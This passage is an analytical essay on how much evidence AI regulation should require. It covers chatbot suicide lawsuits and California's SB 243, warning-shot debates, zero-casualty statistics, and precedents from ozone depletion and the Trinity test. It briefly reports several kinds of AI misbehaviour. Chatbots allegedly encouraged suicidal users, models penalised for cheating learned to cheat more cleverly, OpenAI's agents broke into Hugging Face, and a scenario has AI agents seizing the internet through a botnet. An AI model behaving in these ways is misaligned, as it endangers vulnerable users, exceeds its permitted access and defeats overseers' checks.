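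Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the product had drawn him into a harmful relationship and contributed to his death. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. Judges at that stage assume a plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide what caused his death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury will decide the question.

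Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death, saying that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides. Although the deaths are facts, the claim that a chatbot caused them is an allegation.

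Counting deaths would not be enough to prove that ChatGPT causes suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users. At the world average rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, some 72,000 of them would kill themselves every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few hundred extra deaths would be too small a change to notice, because suicide has many causes and is far more common than the liver cancer that revealed the danger of vinyl chloride. Comparing users with non-users could also mislead, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate indicates how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not whether it helped or harmed them.

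The best evidence of cause is therefore the transcripts, which record what the chatbot wrote to each person before the death. Asbestos researchers had no comparable record. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what the person would have done without it.

California's legislators did not wait for an answer. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, within 20 months of Setzer's death. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Its main duties are these:

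- Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.
- They may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must send a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
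- From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York had already passed a law with similar duties, which took effect in November 2025.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would lead to a complete ban for minors. Californians had the victims' names, ages and transcripts by then, but they still disagreed about how far the law should go.

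Waiting for casualties is most defensible for this kind of AI harm. The deaths were separate, society could absorb and investigate them, and a company can change or withdraw a chatbot it runs. But waiting still led to deaths, and California passed SB 243 well before anyone had epidemiological proof. Anyone who insists on such proof for frontier models should say whether they would have opposed SB 243 for lack of it.

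### Questions that science can state but not answer

For some hazards, people could never collect the casualty figures, however long they waited. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, described this problem in *Science and Trans-Science*. He called a question trans-scientific if people can state it in the language of science but science cannot answer it. Such a question is about facts and has a true answer, but nobody can carry out the experiment needed to find it.

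Weinberg began with low doses of radiation. Results at high doses implied that 150 millirems, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Confirming this directly at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. An easier version of the experiment that he considered would still take about 10 million, and he pointed out that results in mice are hard to apply to people.

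The calculation is the same as for slightly raised cancer risks. To detect a half a per cent excess of mutations, researchers would need so many mice that they would expect about 250,000 mutations even without radiation. Mutations are rare, so this would take billions of mice.

Weinberg's reactor example is closer to the dispute over AI. Engineers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year by testing components, estimating how often each one fails and combining the results. Weinberg found the calculation suspect, partly because the total was so small and partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. To measure the rate directly, someone would have to run perhaps 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and should expect only one accident in that time.

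An accident's casualties can be impossible to count even after it has happened. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that radiation from the 1986 disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people. By then doctors had attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to it. About 100,000 people in the exposed group would be expected to die of cancer anyway, so the radiation would add at most 4 per cent. Differences in smoking and drinking between two populations can easily change cancer deaths by more than that. The estimate of 4,000 therefore comes from a model of dose and risk. Someone who accepts only observed casualties would have to put the toll of the world's worst nuclear accident at a few dozen.

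The chance that an AI-assisted attack will start a pandemic next year is trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense, because nobody can repeat the year many times to measure how often it happens. But researchers can answer some related questions by experiment, such as whether novices do better at laboratory work with a model's help. Legislators should therefore ask which parts of a disputed risk researchers can measure, and insist on evidence for those.

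The concept by itself supports neither alarm nor reassurance, because it implies that science cannot establish whether the risk is large or negligible. Weinberg thought scientists in such a dispute should first make clear where the science ends, and that the public should share with experts the decision beyond that point.

### The dispute over warning shots

Someone may accept all of this and still hope for what people who work on AI policy call a warning shot, a harmful event serious enough to change minds but small enough to recover from. If a warning shot is likely to come before any catastrophe, waiting is much less reckless than it sounds.

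The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said several times in 2026, including in a Guardian column, that an AI chief executive, whom he does not name, told him governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive saw this as the best case and feared that governments would instead stay out and a much larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. The story depends on Russell's word. It is evidence of what one executive thinks politicians will do, but it gives no reason to think they would be right to wait.

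"Chernobyl-scale" also covers a very wide range of disasters. In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell imagines a cyberattack that disables a national power grid or financial system for weeks, or an engineered pathogen. He estimates that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars, and that COVID-19 killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars. By these figures, COVID-19 killed 5,000 times as many people as Chernobyl. A government that plans to learn from a disaster cannot choose where in that range it will fall.

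Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also said in November 2026 that it was only a matter of time before AI caused a catastrophe like Chernobyl, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*. He does not treat this as a reason to delay regulation, and in 2024 he was among the professors who urged California to adopt SB 1047.

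Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any clear warning will come. They are best known for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks humans across the board. On the book's website, in *Will there be warning shots?*, they answer the title's question with "maybe" and then give several reasons not to rely on it:

- *Danger may not grow in proportion to capability.* An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. While systems are weak enough to be safe, their bad behaviour may always look minor or contrived.
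- *The wrong system will cause the accident.* An AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and people would draw lessons about that system. After an AI-assisted pandemic, developers might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.
- *Governments often waste warnings.* COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory leak, and nobody has ruled this out. Yet in August 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares were writing, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction.
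- *Developers cannot yet diagnose their failures.* After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable fault in the wiring near a leaking coolant line, made worse by the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of their seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

Of these reasons, engineers can most easily test the one about diagnosis. The argument from capability is harder to assess because it predicts that there will be no clear warnings, so quiet years and minor incidents both fit it. It may be true, but a legislator can't treat a quiet year as evidence for it.

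People on the other side expect many smaller accidents first. They argue that weak systems will make mistakes before strong ones exist, and that each accident will give engineers a real failure to reproduce and fix, which theory alone could not have supplied. OpenAI has long used a similar argument to defend releasing its models in stages. The most commonly cited precedent is aviation. American investigators examine every crash exhaustively, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that fatal accidents now happen less than once every 20 million flight hours.

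The method works in aviation because aviation passes the five-question test. Crashes are separate events that kill hundreds of people at most, investigators can usually recover the wreckage, and a type of aircraft changes little over the years. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of that type within hours. Chatbots run by companies are roughly comparable, but models that anyone can download are not, because nobody can shut down every copy.

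*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes in more detail what a useful warning would require. The event must happen early enough to allow a response, and it must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. A pandemic would easily be shocking enough, but people might not attribute it to AI, and they might respond by investing in AI for medicine. After a cyberattack by a hostile state, the public would probably direct its anger at the state. These points are persuasive, but the standard is very high. The paper starts from the view that superintelligence would kill everyone and counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action against that. A smaller accident could well win support for testing or reporting rules.

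The two sides disagree about quantities, which a simple model can separate. Suppose that recognisable smaller accidents happen at an average rate of *s* per year and catastrophes at a rate of *c*, and that each smaller accident has a probability *q* of leading to effective rules. If events are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that effective rules arrive before the first catastrophe is

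*qs* / (*qs* + *c*)

If smaller accidents were nine times as common as catastrophes and every one led to effective rules, the chance of getting those rules before a catastrophe would be 90 per cent. If only one in ten did, the chance would fall to about 47 per cent, even with just as many warnings. Much of the argument about whether warnings will come therefore matters less than the argument about what people will do with them. The model's assumptions favour waiting, since they include rules taking effect at once and *c* not rising as AI systems become more capable.

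Evidence could change both *s* and *q*. The aviation view would gain support if accidents became more serious gradually, if outside investigators could reproduce their causes, and if a fault stayed fixed in later models. It would gain more if governments changed binding rules after each serious incident. Yudkowsky and Soares would gain support if the same faults kept returning in subtler forms, or if governments took no action after repeated incidents.

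The evidence so far is mixed. According to Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view. But DT Next's *Loss of control* reported that Soares himself thought the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was possibly a "big moment" for the world, so a fairly small incident can make an impression.

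Governments have also acted without a disaster, at least briefly. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, because tests had shown alarming cyberattack abilities. This counts against the chief executive's prediction, since nobody had died. But the government lifted its restrictions a couple of weeks later, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would keep a burdensome rule in place based on tests.

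In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October, Geoffrey Irving (2026) doubts that such evidence will settle the dispute in time. Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. He does not claim the number is precise and uses it to convey that several basic debates about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he argues that governments must act while still uncertain, and he wants them to pause AI development now.

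Irving is probably right that some of these debates will outlast the time available for a decision, but his case for a pause needs more than that. Uncertainty about a catastrophe can justify a minor burden, such as requiring developers to test their models, without justifying a measure as disruptive as halting development. The choice between them depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on what each measure would achieve, and people who disagree about the likelihood may still agree to require testing.

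## Working out what a record without casualties shows

Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, and no AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe in the roughly four years since. Those years are evidence about the size of the danger, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence is. Here, a "clean" year means one without an AI catastrophe, even if AI caused smaller harms.

### The rule of three

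Doctors face the same problem when they must judge how dangerous a new treatment could be and it has not yet hurt anyone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes parts of the body show up on scans) that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then gave a new agent to 167 patients, and none of them reacted.

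Suppose that every patient has the same chance *p* of a reaction and that one patient's reaction does not affect another's. The chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that fits the record reasonably well, look for the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

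*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 167 patients, it gives an upper 95 per cent confidence bound of 1.8 per cent. If the true risk were any higher, fewer than one in 20 trials of this size would end without a reaction.

That bound is 12 times the known risk of the old agent, so the new one could be much worse. If it were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78 per cent chance that none of the 167 patients was harmed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without deaths or complications. They specified series of more than 30 patients because the approximation is poor for small numbers.

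For a catastrophe, the natural unit is time. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of *t* years without one is *e*^(−*λt*), and the same steps give an upper bound on *λ* of 3/*t*. After four years without a catastrophe, the bound is 0.75 a year, which would mean about a 53 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly six times as long as people have had writing.

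The bound for next year is the same if we count conversations with AI models instead of years, even though people have had billions of conversations in the past four years. If there have been *n* of them, the bound on the risk from each is 3/*n*. If people have a quarter as many conversations next year as in those four years together, the bound on the expected number of catastrophes next year is *n*/4 times 3/*n*, which is 0.75 again.

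Supporters of regulation can also misuse the bound, by presenting it as an estimate. The 53 per cent is the highest annual risk consistent with the record at the usual standard. Winkler and colleagues learned how much this distinction matters from a case in one of their own families. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave about a 2 per cent chance that Casey was ill. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, and it gave about a 5 per cent chance. Using the bound made a dangerous illness seem less likely, even though it had looked like the cautious choice.

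### How far the record should change a belief

A confidence bound separates the hazards that fit the record from those that do not, but Bayes' rule is needed to work out how much the record should change someone's beliefs. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be under each of two hypotheses, then shifts belief towards the one that made the evidence more likely.

Suppose that a legislator is undecided between two possibilities. Either AI carries a fixed chance *h* of catastrophe each year, or the chance is so close to zero that it can be ignored. Four clean years are almost certain in the harmless case and have a probability of (1 − *h*)⁴ in the dangerous one. Starting from even odds, the legislator's belief in the hazard should become

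(1 − *h*)⁴ / (1 + (1 − *h*)⁴)

The table gives the result for several hazards, and for a record five times as long.

| Annual chance of catastrophe, if the hazard is real | Belief in it at the start | After 4 clean years | After 20 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | Below 0.001% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| 2% | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 49.9% | 49.5% |

Anyone who thought in 2022 that each coming year carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe should have largely given up that view by now, but someone who put the chance at 2 per cent a year has almost no reason to change their mind. Yet a 2 per cent annual chance adds up to an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade, which few people would accept from a power station or a dam. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident in the 2 per cent estimate would need to see about 146 years without a catastrophe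 before their confidence fell to 5 per cent.

Most of the estimates that worry legislators are in this lower range. Evan Hubinger's figure of around 10 per cent within a decade is about 1 per cent a year if the chance is spread evenly. Both he and someone who thinks he is badly wrong should have expected four years without a catastrophe, so they need other evidence to settle their disagreement.

The table uses even odds only to make the effect easy to see. A sceptic who began by giving the 2 per cent hazard a 1 per cent chance of being right would now give it about 0.9 per cent. Winkler and colleagues show that we cannot avoid choosing a starting point by relying on the data alone when the event has never happened. Statisticians have several standard ways to represent complete ignorance about a probability, and with plenty of data they all lead to much the same conclusion. But after four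 years without a catastrophe, three of those that Winkler and colleagues discuss put the chance of one next year at 17 per cent, 10 per cent and zero.

They advise using what is already known and saying so openly. In the contrast-agent example, they started from the old agent's risk of 0.15 per cent. Data from the 167 patients, none of whom was harmed, then lowered the estimate for the new agent to 0.022 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.11 per cent instead of 1.8 per cent. This result is much more reassuring, mostly because of long experience with a similar product. There is no earlier rate of AI catastrophe to start from.

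### What engineers learned from software

Engineers ran into this problem when they began letting computers control aircraft. A common requirement for a critical system on a passenger jet was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that a program met such a requirement. They imagined an observer with no prior view of the program's reliability who watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, this observer should give a probability of

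*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

to its running for another *t* hours without one. If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. A clean record therefore gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length, and even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, four years without an AI catastrophe give even odds of four more. That is very weak reassurance, though anyone who knows something about AI should be able to improve on a calculation that assumes they know nothing.

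Butler and Finelli (1991), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion by another method in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait was about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, a single failure would be too few for a good estimate.

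They also examined an obvious way to avoid impossibly long tests. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the computer uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently and the program runs once a second, the chance of a system failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. If they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Assuming independence can therefore change the estimate by a factor of a million, and nobody can check that assumption for failure rates this low without running the long tests. The same problem arises when a developer gives a legislator a risk estimate made by multiplying together the failure rates of several safeguards.

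In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate far more hours of operation, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could recognise a wrong answer. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can gather about it.

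Aviation authorities still allowed aircraft that relied on software to fly. They certified the software on evidence of good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell well short of proof. British guidance for nuclear plants instead limited the reliability that plants could assume for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed better protection had to get it from other, separate safety systems. Such a limit is a sensible way to treat reliability claims that no feasible record could support.

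### The miles a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are a more familiar example of the problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

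That is the best case, with no deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require the cars to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. But a few million miles would be enough to test the cars' record on injuries and minor crashes, because those happen far more often. Near misses are valuable in other industries for the same reason, and analysts can sometimes use them to estimate the rates of events that have never happened.

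In an exchange among safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. He correctly calculated that 100,000 cars, each on the road for an hour a day, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether regulators should allow driverless cars onto the roads in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 could supply the evidence only after regulators had made that decision without it.

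A demand for casualties has the same flaw, because people must be exposed to the risk before the evidence exists. For cars this may be acceptable, since each crash kills a few people and regulators can recall the cars. Strigini himself noted another RAND report that favoured adopting driverless cars quickly, on the grounds that they would save more lives in the long run. That argument applies poorly to a hazard whose first bad outcome might kill millions.

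### A record for something that keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the hazard stays the same from year to year. Strigini says this assumption is normally wrong but defends making it, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions will certainly fail under real ones. In their 1993 paper, he and Littlewood had already explained that a good record transfers to a new product only if the new product is very similar to the old one, and that software engineers had no accepted way to measure similarity. Even a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the one it removed.

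AI models change much faster than aircraft. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the group's index of overall capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Seven weeks without casualties are very weak evidence that a model is safe, because by the rule of three they rule out only a hazard that strikes more than about 22 times a year.

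These figures exaggerate the turnover in two ways. People go on using a model after it loses the lead, so its record keeps growing. Some changes of leader also reflect tiny differences in score. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, a gap far smaller than the margin of error on either. But small gains add up. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, so the best score rose by about 11 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. The index does not measure danger, so this rise need not make a model more dangerous. But it does mean that the model on sale today can do things that the model with the longer record could not.

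The effect on the bound depends on whether the rate of catastrophes is rising or falling. Suppose the rate doubles every year as models become more capable. If next year's rate is *r*, the rates in the past four years were *r*/2, *r*/4, *r*/8 and *r*/16, which add up to 15*r*/16. Setting this sum equal to 3 gives an upper bound on *r* of 3.2 a year, about four times the earlier bound. If developers' safeguards instead halve the rate every year, the past rates add up to 30*r*, and the bound falls to 0.1 a year.

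The same four years without casualties thus support bounds that differ by a factor of 32, depending on whether the hazard is growing or shrinking. The record cannot show which is happening, so people who take comfort from it are usually assuming an answer, as NASA's managers did when earlier shuttle flights reassured them before they launched Challenger.

### Records that nobody survives to read

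A more philosophical objection is that people could never have observed a record that ended in extinction. Everyone who looks back finds that humanity has survived, whether the danger was large or small. For this reason, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which discusses fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, argues that the planet's long survival is not, by itself, good evidence that such disasters are rare. The paper proposes a bound on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that avoids this problem, but the bound applies only to natural causes, so it does not help with a technology that people invented recently.

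Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period, and only a 10 per cent chance of leaving anyone to study it if it does. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no catastrophe, 5 have a catastrophe with survivors, and 45 have a catastrophe that leaves no observers. Observers therefore find a catastrophe in 5 of the 55 histories they can see, or about 9 per cent, although the true chance was 50 per cent. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model of this kind to define an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", which measures how badly such observers underestimate the danger. Its main example is the asteroid impact of 65 million years ago. A much smaller impact might have spared the dinosaurs, and a much larger one might have left no ancestors for humans.

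In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the "anthropic shadow". They argued that a severe disaster in the recent past would have left no time for observers to evolve again, so observers will not find one in their own past. For this reason, they argued, counts of old craters and eruptions may make such disasters look rarer than they are.

Critics accept that nobody can observe their own extinction, but they think survival can still be informative. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the supposed bias does not exist. An older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie helps show why someone might think so. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, hears the shots and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no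 explanation. The marksmen are much more likely to have missed on purpose than by accident.

In the case of AI, the critics have the better argument. People in 2022 could have predicted that humanity would still be alive in 2026, with a probability of (1 − *h*)⁴ if the hazard was real and threatened extinction. That prediction came true, and it should count as evidence in the ordinary way. The argument is harder to make for asteroid impacts millions of years ago, because nobody was there beforehand to make a prediction.

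This dispute matters very little for anyone writing rules. Even if the shadow made the record worthless, it could only cancel the reassurance from clean years and return the estimated risk to its level before them. Belief in a 2 per cent annual hazard, for example, would stay at 50 per cent instead of falling to 48. The difference is large only for hazards so severe that survival was already surprising. The argument also applies in full only to events that leave no observers, and legislators set their thresholds far lower. One California bill set its threshold at 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and billions of people would survive to observe a disaster on that scale.

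### What failed predictions are worth

Sceptics can often point out that people have predicted disaster before and been wrong, which is a better argument than the clean record itself. Such failures are evidence against the forecasters' views. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of the year, and another gives 10 per cent. If the year ends without one, the second forecaster had given that outcome nine times the probability that the first did. A legislator who trusted them equally at the start should now be 90 per cent confident in the second. If both repeat their forecasts each year and three years pass without a catastrophe, the odds against the first forecaster's view reach 729 to 1.

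How much credibility a forecaster loses when no catastrophe occurs depends on what they claimed. Someone who warned of a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year gave a 92 per cent chance to four years without one, and has lost almost no credibility. It would be a mistake to say that this person "predicted doom" and was wrong. Many warnings about AI carry no date or probability, so they cannot be scored. That should not count in their favour, and a legislator can reasonably give them less weight than precise warnings that have survived a test.

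In December 2024 the Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* made a claim specific enough to check, that the signs already visible were "about as strong as we are likely to get before the first catastrophe". Nearly two years later there has been no catastrophe, but there was a stronger sign in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The word "likely" leaves some room, but the claim has held up poorly, which is a reason to put less trust in the Center's sense of how close disaster is.

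The same essay makes a better point about disasters that happen for the first time. It notes that geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 despite more than a century of quiet. However, they had evidence of the volcano's earlier eruptions from the deposits they had studied. The example is also a warning that came true. Judging how far to trust such warnings would require counting the ones that did not come true as well.

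Failed predictions by other people about other dangers are weaker evidence. They can lower a careful person's initial confidence in a warning, because they show that sincere alarm is common and often mistaken. But, like the Mayan prophecy, they have little bearing on a warning based on test results. Anyone who said that AI systems would be unable to do something dangerous that they have since done should lose credibility at the same rate as someone whose warning failed.

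## Building a case from mechanism and modelling

A lack of past casualties is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, and casualties can come too late to be useful as evidence. People have still had to decide what to do about disasters that had not happened, usually by working out how the disaster would come about and how likely each step was. Some of these judgements were very good, though even the good ones often got the numbers wrong.

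### Ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning in the journal *Nature*. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs seemed exceptionally safe because they react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland saw that, for the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. The gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and there:

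1. Ultraviolet light would break a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine would take an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The product would meet a loose oxygen atom and release the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react again, destroying tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Chemists could check each reaction in a laboratory. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, in roughly the amounts expected if almost none had broken down. But nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, let alone found a person with a cancer caused by that loss.

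DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol half a century earlier. The US government acted sooner on CFCs than it had on leaded petrol. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, plausibly between 2 and 20 per cent. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in most aerosols, which made up about half of American use. The ban was fairly easy to accept because other propellants were cheap and many customers had already given up the sprays.

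| Decision | What people knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, US aerosol ban | The reactions worked in the laboratory, and CFCs were reaching the stratosphere | Whether CFCs had yet destroyed any ozone |
| 1987, Montreal Protocol | Ozone over Antarctica was falling by about a third every spring | What caused the fall, and whether ozone was declining elsewhere |
| 1990, agreement to end CFC production | Chlorine caused the Antarctic loss, and ozone had declined over northern countries too | How many people would fall ill |

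British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. No model had predicted it, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Their estimates of long-term global ozone loss had risen to about 16 per cent in 1979 and then fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, so a legislator relying on the latest estimate would have been least concerned in the year before the hole was reported.

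Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements that month. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still maintained that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

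Ozone is the favourite example of people who want early action, but they chose it because the warning came true, so it should be weighed against a warning that did not. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners might destroy up to half of the ozone layer. By the end of the decade, better measurements of the reaction rates had reduced the expected effect to almost nothing. Johnston also had a plausible mechanism, and most of his chemistry was sound. A mechanism shows that a harm is possible and helps researchers decide what to measure next, but the size of the harm depends on quantities that they may get badly wrong.

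### The Trinity test

Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, some of the bomb's designers feared that it might destroy the world. According to Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, a Spanish-language opinion piece, Edward Teller raised the problem at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in July 1942. The heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released enough energy to ignite the surrounding air, and the burning continued to spread in the same way, the whole atmosphere would burn.

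The physicists could settle this by comparing the energy that fusion adds to the hot air with the energy that radiation carries away, since the fire spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and concluded that the loss is always greater. Robert Serber, who was also there, later recalled that the question had taken a few hours.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the full argument in August 1946, a year after the test. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, for example, so they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started". At extreme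 temperatures, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. They ended by admitting a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work.

In 2026 some critics of AI warnings took the Trinity nuclear test as their model. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* responds to a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The article accepts that this deserves serious investigation. But it argues that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, so analysts should assess capability, likelihood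 and consequence separately.

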